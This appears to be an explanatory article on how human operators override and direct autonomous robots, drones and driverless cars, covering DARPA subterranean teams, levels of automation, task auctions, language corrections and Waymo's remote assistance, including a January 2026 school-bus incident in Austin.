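# Human override and directability of autonomous systems: intervention in real time and its side effects

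## What directing an autonomous system at work involves

Autonomous systems such as search robots, driverless cars, drone swarms and software agents choose most of their own actions, but people supervise them and occasionally change what they are doing while they run. Research on human override and directability covers how people make these changes, how the system responds, and what side effects follow. Most of it comes from robotics and from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, but people need to intervene in other fields too. Nash (2024) coded 189 reports of software incidents in which automation played a part and found that people had to step in to resolve 75% of them.

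Suppose three robots are searching a collapsed tunnel for survivors while one person at the entrance watches a map of their positions and a camera image from each. Two robots are working normally, but the third keeps approaching a heap of rubble and backing off because its estimate of the gap beside the heap hovers around the width it needs. The person can step in, or wait a while in case the robot gets through on its own.

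That person is the *operator*, who supervises one or more autonomous systems and can influence them while they run. An *intervention* is any operator input that changes, or is meant to change, what the robot does next. The operator could drive the robot through the gap with a joystick, click a point on the far side, or tell the robot to give up on this branch and search the next one. These are all *explicit tasking*, which means giving the system a movement, route, task or goal. The operator could instead mark the gap as passable on the robot's map and leave the planner to work out the rest. This is *indirect information*, which changes what the system treats as true or how it weighs its options, but leaves the choice of action to the system.

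An *override* is an intervention that replaces the system's own choice of action. Driving a robot by joystick is an override, but marking the map is not, even if the robot ends up in the same place. Sending a destination overrides a robot that is already on its way elsewhere, but not one that is idle. Working interfaces tend to offer all these kinds of input. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which the operator can drive a robot, assign it a task, or mark a region as a priority and let the robots divide the work.

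### The intervention loop

An intervention begins when the operator notices a problem, decides what to do and sends a command. A rule then determines whether the robot follows that command or its own plan. After the robot responds, control returns to the robot.

In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that find objects underground. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots on the course, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) contains a detailed log of the run by Team MARBLE, which came third with four robots. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times, for a total of about 18 of the 60 minutes.

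Trouble is hard to notice, because a robot that stands still may be stuck, planning or waiting. An operator can miss a problem or see one where there is none. MARBLE's supervisor twice took control of a robot for about 20 seconds to keep it from leaving the course. This was purely a precaution, since the planner already counted the area outside as explored and the robots should have had no reason to go there. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes an interface that let Team CERBERUS's supervisor override a robot and also request specific sensor data from it, so the supervisor could check before intervening.

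An operator must decide whether to intervene and what kind of input to give, and can easily choose one that takes a lot of time. When one robot's planner failed in dense fog, MARBLE's supervisor drove the robot through manually using compressed low-resolution video, which took almost ten minutes. Back under its own control, the robot explored new areas and made six finds, which earned a third of the team's points. The supervisor could spend those ten minutes on one robot only because the others were working without help.

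The command then has to reach the robot. Later in the run, the supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to walk a legged robot down the stairs beside a subway platform, and failed because the radio link kept dropping out. Delay alone can rule out some kinds of help. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) worked with a simulated humanoid robot over a network with at least half a second of lag. A remote operator could contribute little to the robot's balance at that delay, so the team focused on making its own walking reliable.

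When a command arrives, the robot usually already has its own plan. *Arbitration* is the rule that decides what happens when the human and machine commands differ. The human command may take priority, or the software may blend the two, or it may block a command that would tip the robot over. An operator who does not know which rule is in force can run into trouble. If the operator pushes the stick forward and collision avoidance holds the robot back, the screen shows a stationary robot, which looks the same as a failed connection.

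A robot can accept a command and still respond wrongly. If ordered to reach a point beyond the rubble, it may set off on a long detour through another tunnel. Problems can also arise at *handback*, when control returns to the machine, because a robot that resumes its old plan may turn round and drive straight back to the gap.

### Seeing, predicting and directing

These failures often happen because the operator doesn't know the robot's state or what it will do next. Few come from the lack of a control; the operator in the tunnel, for example, has a joystick.

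In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers should build two properties into automated systems from the beginning. *Observability* lets people see what the automation is doing and will do next, and *directability* lets them redirect it "fluently" when they see a need. They objected to routinely blaming failures on "human error", because many systems work at all only because people make up for uncommunicative machines.

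In 2004 Klein and colleagues, Woods among them, published ten challenges for making automation a team player. Predictability appears there as a challenge of its own, next to directability. As Johnson and colleagues point out, though, the 2004 list has only the machine taking direction. Their own version runs in both directions, so that a robot may also direct a person, for instance by asking for help. They define the three properties roughly as follows:

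- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to others.
- Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- Directability means being able to direct others and to take direction from them. It includes commands and task assignments, and also suggestions, warnings and other information that one expects to alter behaviour.

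Both explicit tasking and indirect information count as direction, but either is close to useless without the other two properties. An operator who cannot see why the robot has stopped may correct the wrong thing, and one who cannot tell what it would have done anyway cannot know whether the command was necessary. MARBLE's two needless rescues at the edge of the course seem to have happened because the operator could not tell what the robot would have done without help.

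Johnson's team learned this by trial and error while preparing for DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest for simulated humanoids. For a task that involved picking up a hose, the team recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a script. The script failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then played the script back step by step and displayed each action in advance. The operator could now see a failure coming, but could only abort and write a new script. The method became dependable once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over the five hose runs in the contest, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed.

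The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, since the teams differed in many other ways, including their walking software. The sequence of failed versions is probably better evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's means of seeing and directing changed.

People who write requirements for autonomous systems appear to give more space to making the system's status visible than to letting humans override it or shut it down. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. It puts 35 under visibility of the system's status and 11 under override and shutdown. Another nine ask the robot to monitor how the human is performing, and five come under visibility of the human's status, which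 covers information that passes from the human to the robot. One of those five asks that users be able to enter informal priorities. This is a way to direct the robot by giving it information, and the taxonomy classes it as information sharing rather than control. The counts depend on which 14 sources the researchers chose, so they are a rough guide to how much attention each topic gets and weak evidence of its importance.

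The three properties have since spread beyond robots. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a "directability dashboard" for spacecraft operators. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) discusses the same requirements for AI at work, but notes that researchers still dispute whether meeting them makes a machine a teammate. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each property as the designer's intended form of cooperation needs, and they warn that too much information can do as much harm as too little.

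### One row for the stuck robot

To decide how much directability is enough, Johnson and colleagues use *interdependence analysis*, a table that lists each capacity a task requires and who could supply it. Colours show how able each party is. For the party who performs the task, green means able, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some capacity but too little, and red means none. For a supporting party, red means no help is possible, orange means the performer cannot manage without the help, yellow means help would make the result more reliable, and green means help would make the work more efficient.

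One of their examples, from earlier work by Fong, is a robot that asked its operator about obstacles. It closely matches the tunnel case. The capacity needed is judging whether the gap is passable, and the table below shows two ways of dividing that work.

| Who does what | Performer | Supporter | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives, operator helps to judge the gap | Robot: yellow | Operator: yellow | A picture of the gap, a robot that stops and asks, an answer that changes its route |
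| Operator judges the gap and drives | Operator: orange, cannot see the gap unaided | Robot: orange, must supply the view | Live video, a steady link, control of speed and steering |

In the first arrangement, the picture provides observability, the robot's habit of stopping to ask provides predictability, and the answer's effect on the route provides directability. Fong's version used a handheld screen that showed an image and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the operator's help was optional and a lost link did little harm. In the second arrangement, a lost link leaves the robot standing still, as it did on MARBLE's stairs. Asking seems better when the robot is unsure about one gap, but when fog blinds the planner for a whole stretch of tunnel, driving by hand may be the only thing that works.

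### Levels of automation

An older approach ranks systems by how much the machine does alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation for remote-control underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that it was not originally intended as guidance for design.

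Designers used it that way anyway, and criticism followed. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the whole practice of dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better. The practice treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation changes the work itself, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it.

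Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", although later users had applied it to whole missions. They also noticed that the scale, which people use to discuss human control, lists no stop function for level 6, even though the description of that level gives the person plenty of time to stop the computer.

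David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had developed a scale of their own in the 1990s, defended the idea in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out their reply in four points:

- Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, by showing the ways in which people and machines can share a function.
- They offer a systematic way to study what automation does to workload, performance and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on).
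- They can change while the system runs, so they do not fix the division of work for good.
- Designers have to make these choices anyway.

Levels of automation can change during a mission, which answers the criticism that they are rigid. This is a weaker answer to the criticism that they treat people and machines as interchangeable, because changing the level still transfers a piece of work from one to the other, and the critics argue that the transfer changes the work.

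The defence of levels of automation is weaker on whether they predict how people perform, which experiments have to settle. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked at the 18 studies in a well-known meta-analysis and found that only four had used anyone other than students, and that the results of those four were inconsistent. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation made no difference to performance or workload, and it raised situation awareness, where laboratory work would predict a fall. They also cite several airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not fit a single ordered scale. Kaber responds to the patchy evidence by proposing finer levels and better descriptions of how people respond to each,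 a position he repeated in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019).

New scales keep appearing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels for software agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" here means a user who directs every action, which is narrower than the sense above. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any point, while an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted this scale to sort agents by risk.

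Levels of automation seem good enough for stating who may act without asking whom. They are a poor guide to whether the person in the tunnel can help, because an operator has the same veto over a level 6 robot whether they have a clear view of the rubble or are busy with another robot. Interdependence analysis does address this, but it also lacks a large body of experiments, and the strongest evidence for it is a contest that its inventors won.

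### Side effects

Neither approach deals much with what happens after the robot is through the gap. A *side effect* is a change that an intervention causes but the operator did not intend, and it can affect the machine, other machines or people.

The gap stays marked as passable on the robot's map, so the robot may use it an hour later, after more of the roof has come down. If the system learns from corrections, it may also take more risks with other heaps of rubble, though nobody asked it to.

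When robots share maps or divide tasks among themselves, directing one robot can affect the others. A wrong mark on one robot's map can spread to the whole team. An order that sends one robot down the far branch also makes it unavailable for the work it would otherwise have done, and its teammates change their routes to cover that work.

The effects on people are mostly on their attention, and they are easy to overlook because a mission log records what the operator did but not what went unwatched. MARBLE had limited itself to four robots so that its supervisor could keep track of them all. Yet 22 seconds into the failed attempt on the stairs, another robot, walking under its own control, slipped on a slick rock, fell over and was out of the mission. It is impossible to know whether a supervisor who wasn't busy with the stairs would have seen the rock in time.

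## Giving the system tasks: routes, goals and assignments

MARBLE's supervisor was steering one robot by hand when another fell. Steering is the most detailed kind of explicit tasking, and it leaves the operator the least time for anything else. A less detailed command frees up the operator's time but leaves more decisions to the machine.

| Command | Operator supplies | Machine decides | Attention and radio link |
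|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Speed and direction, continuously | Balance and motor control, sometimes collision avoidance | Full attention, live view, very short delay |
| Waypoint | A place to reach | Path and speed | Brief, but again for every point; small messages |
| Named task | A kind of task and a place | Route, steps within the task, sometimes which robot does it | A few clicks; the link can drop once the message arrives |
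| Play | The name of a pre-agreed plan and a few details | Who does what, and every method left open | A few selections, plus time to check the plan |
| Goal in ordinary language | A sentence | What the sentence means, then how to do it | Seconds to say, plus time to check that the machine has it right |

### Steering, waypoints and named tasks

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that each unmanned aircraft then flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people, all fully occupied with low-level control and often using a joystick. They argued that one person cannot steer several vehicles at once this way, and that a crew for each vehicle would make them less cost-effective.

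A walking robot has to keep its own balance even when someone steers it, if the network has the kind of delay Johnson's team faced. Planning tolerates more delay, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, so giving the robot a destination can still work over a link that is too slow for steering.

Waypoints can be more or less exact. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes three kinds that Team CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led group that came second in DARPA's underground contest, used for its drones. The first fixes a point in space, which helps to get a drone through a narrow opening. The second fixes the position on the map and leaves the height open. The third is a plane, such as an imaginary wall across a tunnel, which the drone may reach at any point. The operator can use planes to send a drone a hundred metres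 down a tunnel and then left without knowing exactly where the tunnel runs.

Waypoints have to reach the robot by radio, a weakness the team discovered at a 2019 round of the contest. Its robots could already do simple exploration on their own, but the operators had had little time to train and preferred to place waypoints by hand. The robots kept driving over the communication nodes that relayed the signal, and the operators spent much of their time troubleshooting the network. Afterwards the team prioritized robots that could keep working together out of radio range.

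By the 2021 final, the operator normally directed the ground robots through named tasks. *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* (Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) lists four: explore, exchange data with the base, go to a place, and drop a communication node. The robots create the first two themselves, and only the operator can create the others. To have a robot drop a node, the operator chooses a spot on the map. The robot finds its way there, releases the node and moves clear to avoid hitting it.

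The team kept the joystick and waypoints as well, and used them a good deal. Chen and colleagues recorded what kind of command each ground robot was carrying out during the hour-long final:

| Robot | Its own tasks | Tasks the operator created or prioritized | Direct commands or joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.8% | 4.1% | 30.0% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12.5% | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Bluey (legged) | 14.1% | 72.8% | 13.1% |
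| Bingo (legged) | 10.5% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Bear's figure stands out because Bingo dropped out of contact after about 20 minutes. The operator then moved Bear from waypoint to waypoint as a travelling relay, hoping to reach the missing robots. The percentages measure the robots' time, not the operator's. A legged robot could work through prioritized tasks for minutes at a time, sometimes out of radio range, while the operator did something else. Robinson and colleagues found a similar preference in their trials of the same system, where robots spent 70% of mission time under this kind of loose direction.

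### Plays

A named task usually occupies one robot, so an operator who wants several robots to act together has to give several commands in the right order. Miller and colleagues borrowed a solution from team sports, where a quarterback calls a *play*, a plan the whole team has learned in advance, and the players fill in the details as the situation requires. The researchers built their Playbook interface for a DARPA programme whose goal was for one person to control five or more unmanned combat aircraft in a military simulation.

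A play depends on a *shared task model*, a tree of tasks that both the operator's screen and the planning software use. In one example, a ground attack must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out. It may also include an attack on the air defences, for which the tree lists three methods. The operator can specify the mission down to any level of the tree and leave the rest to the planner.

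Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a mission called "airfield denial". Once the operator has chosen the play, the software prompts the operator for a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have the planner pick the aircraft and work out the rest. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. The operator can also open the step for flying in and choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed. The planner must report when it cannot meet all the instructions, for instance because the targets are beyond fuel range.

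Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate: set a goal, set a plan, name things to avoid, name things to include, or rank outcomes by how desirable they are. The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. A machine with a goal should reach it by any available means, but a machine with a plan should follow the plan whatever the result, or report that it can't. Suppose the operator in the tunnel wants a robot at the far shaft, and the left-hand passage is blocked. If the instruction was "Reach the shaft", the robot can go round by the right, but if it was "Take the left passage to the shaft", the robot should stop and report. Giving a plan when only the goal matters may therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily.

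The Playbook prototype was a tool for planning before take-off, so the five selections measure planning effort and are weaker evidence about redirecting aircraft already in flight. Miller points out that if the operator calls "airfield denial" for an aircraft that is already circling, the take-off step no longer applies, and the software has to drop it or mark it as done. Any plan that assumes a fresh start has this problem when someone calls it halfway through a mission.

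In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested the use of plays while robots were operating. In three experiments, one person supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. The team concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. This is useful support, but it comes from a game with simple rules, and Miller was one of the researchers.

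Delegation can also avoid the objection that a single level of automation cannot describe a whole mission. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks. An operator can then, for example, specify an attack in detail and leave the flight home entirely to the planner.

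### How a human task enters a team that bids

In Playbook, a central planner can choose which aircraft does each task. Robots underground lose contact with any central computer, so the CSIRO team had them divide tasks among themselves by auction. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus* and similar work use related methods, and *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) describes an auction among drones in underground mines.

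Each robot keeps a *bundle*, an ordered list of tasks it intends to do. A task carries a reward that shrinks with the time the robot would need to finish it. The bid is the amount by which the new task would raise the total value of the bundle:

bid = value of the bundle with the new task − value of the bundle without it

Suppose every task is worth 10 points and loses a tenth of its remaining value each minute. An idle robot that could finish the task in two minutes bids 8.1, and an idle robot that needs five minutes bids 5.9. A third robot could also finish in two minutes, but only by postponing another task from minute two to minute four. That delay lowers the other task's value by 1.5 points, so the third robot bids 6.6, and the first robot wins the task.

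The robots broadcast their bids and all apply the same rule, so they reach the same result without a central coordinator. In this family of methods, a robot that loses a bid moves on to the next task in its bundle (*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, 2026).

A human task enters the same auction. The operator chooses the type and place, and the base station sends the task out to the robots. The station passes bids along but makes none, since it cannot drive anywhere. Tasks from the operator have a higher priority by default, and the software treats higher priority as an infinitely higher reward. Whichever robot wins will therefore do the operator's task before any exploring of its own. The operator can also name a robot and give it the task directly, even if another robot is already carrying it out. (Priorities can cover a whole region of the map as well,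 which is a form of indirect information.)

An order affects only the robots that receive it. If the team splits into two groups that have no radio contact with each other, each group may assign the same task to one of its members. When the groups regain contact, the robot with the lower bid drops the task. Until then, a robot out of range can keep doing work that the operator has already given to another robot.

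*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms* gives an example of how an order to one robot can change what another does. Two robots had divided the exploration between them, and the operator told one to return home. The other immediately took over the tasks the first had released. This side effect was welcome, but it can be hard to see why a robot has changed course. Chen and colleagues report that the operator had to guess whether a robot had chosen a task because of a conflict with another robot, a priority or a manual order, and they proposed a display that would show the reason.

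### What one order does to the rest of the team

The effect is easy to calculate in a small example. Three robots each do one of three tasks, and the aim is to minimize the total working time. Times are in minutes.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Robot B | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Robot C | 9 | 3 | 7 |

There are six possible allocations. The best gives task 1 to A, task 2 to C and task 3 to B, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 minutes.

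Now the operator decides that task 3 is important and orders A to do it, which takes 9 minutes. The best remaining assignment is B on task 1 and C on task 2, which brings the total to 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 minutes. B has switched tasks, although the operator commanded only A. The order is also counterproductive, because task 3 now takes 9 minutes instead of the 4 that B would have needed.

If the operator marks task 3 as urgent without naming a robot, the assignments stay the same. Robot B keeps task 3 because it is the fastest at it, and there is no reason to switch the other two robots.

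Marking a task as urgent is harmless here because each task already has its fastest robot. Suppose C could do task 3 in 3 minutes instead of 7. The best ordinary allocation would still be the same, with a total of 9 minutes. But if the operator marks task 3 as urgent and it goes to the fastest robot, C moves to it from task 2. The best arrangement for the others is A on task 2 and B on task 1, which brings the total to 10 minutes. All three robots have changed jobs so that the urgent task finishes a minute sooner. The change may well be worthwhile, but the operator probably wouldn't expect a single click to cause it.

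Naming a robot makes sense when the operator knows something that the software's calculation leaves out, for example that only A carries a gas sensor. The extra six minutes are then necessary to use the sensor. If the task included the sensor requirement, the software could still choose the best robot among those that qualify. Real teams have longer task lists and incomplete maps, and finding the best allocation quickly becomes impractical, so auctions are used to find a good one instead. This also makes the knock-on effects of naming a robot harder to predict.

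### Changing the task in ordinary language

Language lets an operator give commands that the system's designers didn't define in advance. Short instructions at the start of a task already work fairly well. *Instruct2Act* (2026) reports a 90% success rate over 80 trials in which a robot was told to move objects, pour, wipe a table or hand something to a person. Of the eight failures, three came from movement control, including missed objects and slipping grips, and three from general faults such as the system hanging.

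Changing the instruction halfway is much harder. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test two learned controllers, which turn camera images and an instruction into short bursts of movement. When the user switched to another task after three bursts, one controller completed the new task in only 7% of attempts and the other in 20%. They had learned each task from its usual starting position, so their training had not covered an arm already reaching for something else. Miller's airborne aircraft posed much the same difficulty, but these controllers have no equivalent of the take-off step that someone could simply delete.

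The remedy was to have the robot first undo its movements, by running its past commands backwards with the gripper open, and then start on the new instruction. Success rose to 91% and 100%. A change of object within the same task, such as "the milk, not the butter", was easier. The controllers managed it in 71% and 47% of attempts without the reversal, and in every attempt with it. The method needs no extra training, but it returns only the arm to its earlier position, so it can't take a carton back out of the basket or undo a coffee spill.

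*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps whatever the robot has finished. After each burst of movement, an AI model checks whether the current step is complete, looks for the cause of any failure and revises the next instruction to fit the current situation. On real robots, average success rose from 45% to 62% with one controller and from 51% to 70% with another. Because a model rather than a person made the corrections, these figures show how well a robot can use a revised instruction, but not whether a busy operator would notice the fault and phrase the correction well.

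Studies of corrective instructions in human-robot collaboration are still small. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), the system's first selection was right in 8 of 8 trials. After an instruction such as a change of tool size, its selection was right in 6 of 8. Eight trials are too few to show how much harder it is to select correctly after an instruction.

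Language is also a poor substitute for the joystick. Zhang and colleagues added an unknown constant error to a robot's movements, and an AI model that watched the robot supplied advice such as "push right, slightly". When they appended this advice to the instruction, success under a random error fell from 42% to 16%. The controller reacted to the presence of extra text and moved the same way even when the advice was reversed. After they trained the controller to read the advice through a separate input, success reached 84%.

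In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person makes this kind of correction with one sentence. After watching a video of a failed attempt, they describe the direction, size and timing of the change, and the robot applies it on every later attempt. This suits a robot that is attempting the right thing but moving slightly wrongly. The robot also applies the correction to attempts that would have succeeded without it, so the method helps only if the correction rescues more attempts than it spoils.

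### Unclear and conflicting instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested two controllers on reworded requests and on indirect ones such as "The stove needs to be on now", which could be a remark or a command. One controller succeeded in only 51% of attempts and the other in 76%. When an AI model first rewrote the indirect requests as plain commands, such as "turn on the stove", the success rates rose to 73% and 90%.

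Deciding how a new instruction relates to the previous one is harder. "The milk, not the butter" replaces the object but doesn't specify a destination, so the robot has to keep the destination from the earlier instruction. In *RoboThink*, the robot carries on if the new wording expresses the same request. If the new wording corrects an instruction that the user did not want, the robot reverses its movements before starting again. A robot that confuses the two cases may undo good progress or continue from a position where the new instruction is likely to fail. Each call to the AI model to check this took about eight seconds, during which the robot stood still.

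Some instructions are meant to last. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed a series of corrections to a robot arm, such as telling it to avoid electronics when carrying coffee. Each correction updated what the software had learned, and the movements in later rounds reflected all the corrections so far. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it makes conflicts harder to spot. Someone who has taught the arm to keep coffee away from laptops and later types "take the shortest way" may mean that the old rule no longer applies, or may have forgotten it.

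## Steering by information: answers, map changes and signals

A person who tells a robot arm to keep coffee away from laptops gives it a lasting preference and leaves every movement to the software. An operator can also supply a fact instead of an instruction, such as that a gap is wide enough or that a lane has closed. The software then selects the action, and sometimes the machine carries on as before.

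### Beliefs, weights and choices

In a standard model of decision-making, the machine chooses the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum, over all possible situations, of (probability of the situation × value of the action in that situation)

The probabilities are the machine's *beliefs*. The values depend on *weights*, which set how much a minute's delay matters compared with, say, a scratched door. An explicit task fixes the action itself, or the goal that the values measure. Indirect information changes the beliefs or the weights, and the machine then chooses again. The distinction is less clear at the extremes. When the CSIRO team's software treated an operator's task as infinitely rewarding, the robots still compared rewards, but the effect was the same as an order.

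Suppose a driverless car has stopped at an obstruction and can proceed or wait. Waiting is worth 0. Proceeding is worth 1 if the way is clear and −9 if it is blocked. If the car estimates the probability that the way is clear as p, proceeding has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.9. The car therefore proceeds only if its estimate is at least 90%.

A remote agent now looks at the camera images and reports "clear" or "blocked". The agent says "clear" in 95% of the cases where the way is clear and in 10% of those where it is blocked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the car's new certainty:

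p after "clear" = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p))

| Certainty before the answer | Without an answer | After "clear" | After "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Proceeds | 99%, proceeds | 51%, waits |
| 80% | Waits | 97%, proceeds | 18%, waits |
| 50% | Waits | 90.5%, proceeds | 5%, waits |
| 30% | Waits | 80%, waits | 2%, waits |

The same answer from the same agent gets a car moving if its starting certainty is 80%, but not if it is 30%. The second car is working correctly. It received the answer and gave it the proper weight, but its certainty was still too low for it to move. With these numbers, "clear" gets the car moving only if its starting certainty is about 49% or more. An agent who doesn't know the starting certainty can't tell whether the answer will get the car moving.

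The car that is now 80% certain might still move if a second agent also says "clear". If the two agents' errors are independent, its certainty rises to 97%. If both are looking at the same image full of glare, they will probably make the same mistake, so the second answer adds little.

Changing the weights would also work. If someone cuts the penalty for driving into a blocked road from 9 to 3, the threshold falls to 75% and the car goes. But the lower threshold applies everywhere until someone raises it again, so the car will also accept more risk at the next obstruction, where nobody has checked the road.

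### How remote assistance works

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses *remote assistance*, in which a distant person answers questions from a car and advises it while it keeps doing its own driving. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the person advising can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it. At a building site with oddly placed cones, for example, the car might send a question about which lane the cones close off.

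The agent can influence the route by marking a lane as closed, which is indirect information. The agent can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path, both of which are closer to explicit tasking. The car keeps reading its sensors while it waits for an answer, because the obstruction may clear first. It may also stop despite the answer if its software determines that stopping is safer. Waymo explained after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 that a car may request confirmation before it crosses a junction with dark traffic lights.

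Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car can use or reject whatever the agent sends. On that description, even a proposed path is not an override. However, Waymo also has a US team that handles crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

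In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes the company's description and argues that the agents are drivers in a very real sense, though not full remote drivers. Going by the table, both descriptions can be accurate. At 30% the car decides regardless of the agent's answer, but at 50% or 80% the answer determines whether the car moves, even though the agent never steers. Cars presumably send most of their questions when they are unsure, so Koopman's description seems to fit many of the important cases.

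Remote assistance also depends on the car requesting help. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, and nothing prompts a request when the car's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of this supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent human intervention.

### A wrong answer in Austin

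On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road to pick up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

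The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

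The car's ability to reject advice is supposed to prevent this. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Zoox, which also runs driverless taxis, said this held even if the remote worker was looking at outdated images. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on the claim.

The constructed example shows how the car can act on a wrong answer. Suppose the car is 50% sure that the way is clear at each of 200 obstructions, and 100 of them really are clear. The agent says "clear" at 95 of those and at 10 of the blocked ones. The car proceeds all 105 times, including 10 times when it should not have. At the values given earlier, the right answers gain 95 points and the wrong ones lose 90, so the advice gains only 5 points overall. The car can't pick out the 10 wrong answers because its own evidence is evenly balanced. It can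 reject a wrong answer only when its own evidence points strongly enough the other way, and then it has less need to ask.

Markey's office also raised the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered old images. Neither explanation looks strong. The licensing concern is mainly about Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and a car travelling at that street's limit of 35 miles an hour covers a little over two metres in that time. If an agent takes five seconds to look and reply, the same car covers almost 80 metres, so the agent's response time is usually the larger source of outdated advice. In this case, the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left, so even an old image should have shown them.

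The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking them separately would at least have shown which part the agent got wrong.

Waymo had already changed its software to deal with school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had come after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A fix to the car's own behaviour may do little when the mistake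 is in an answer from outside, as in Austin, where the car stopped and set off only after the agent replied.

One confirmed case doesn't show how common wrong answers are. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff help, so outsiders couldn't calculate an error rate even if they knew the number of errors.

### Priority regions and no-go zones

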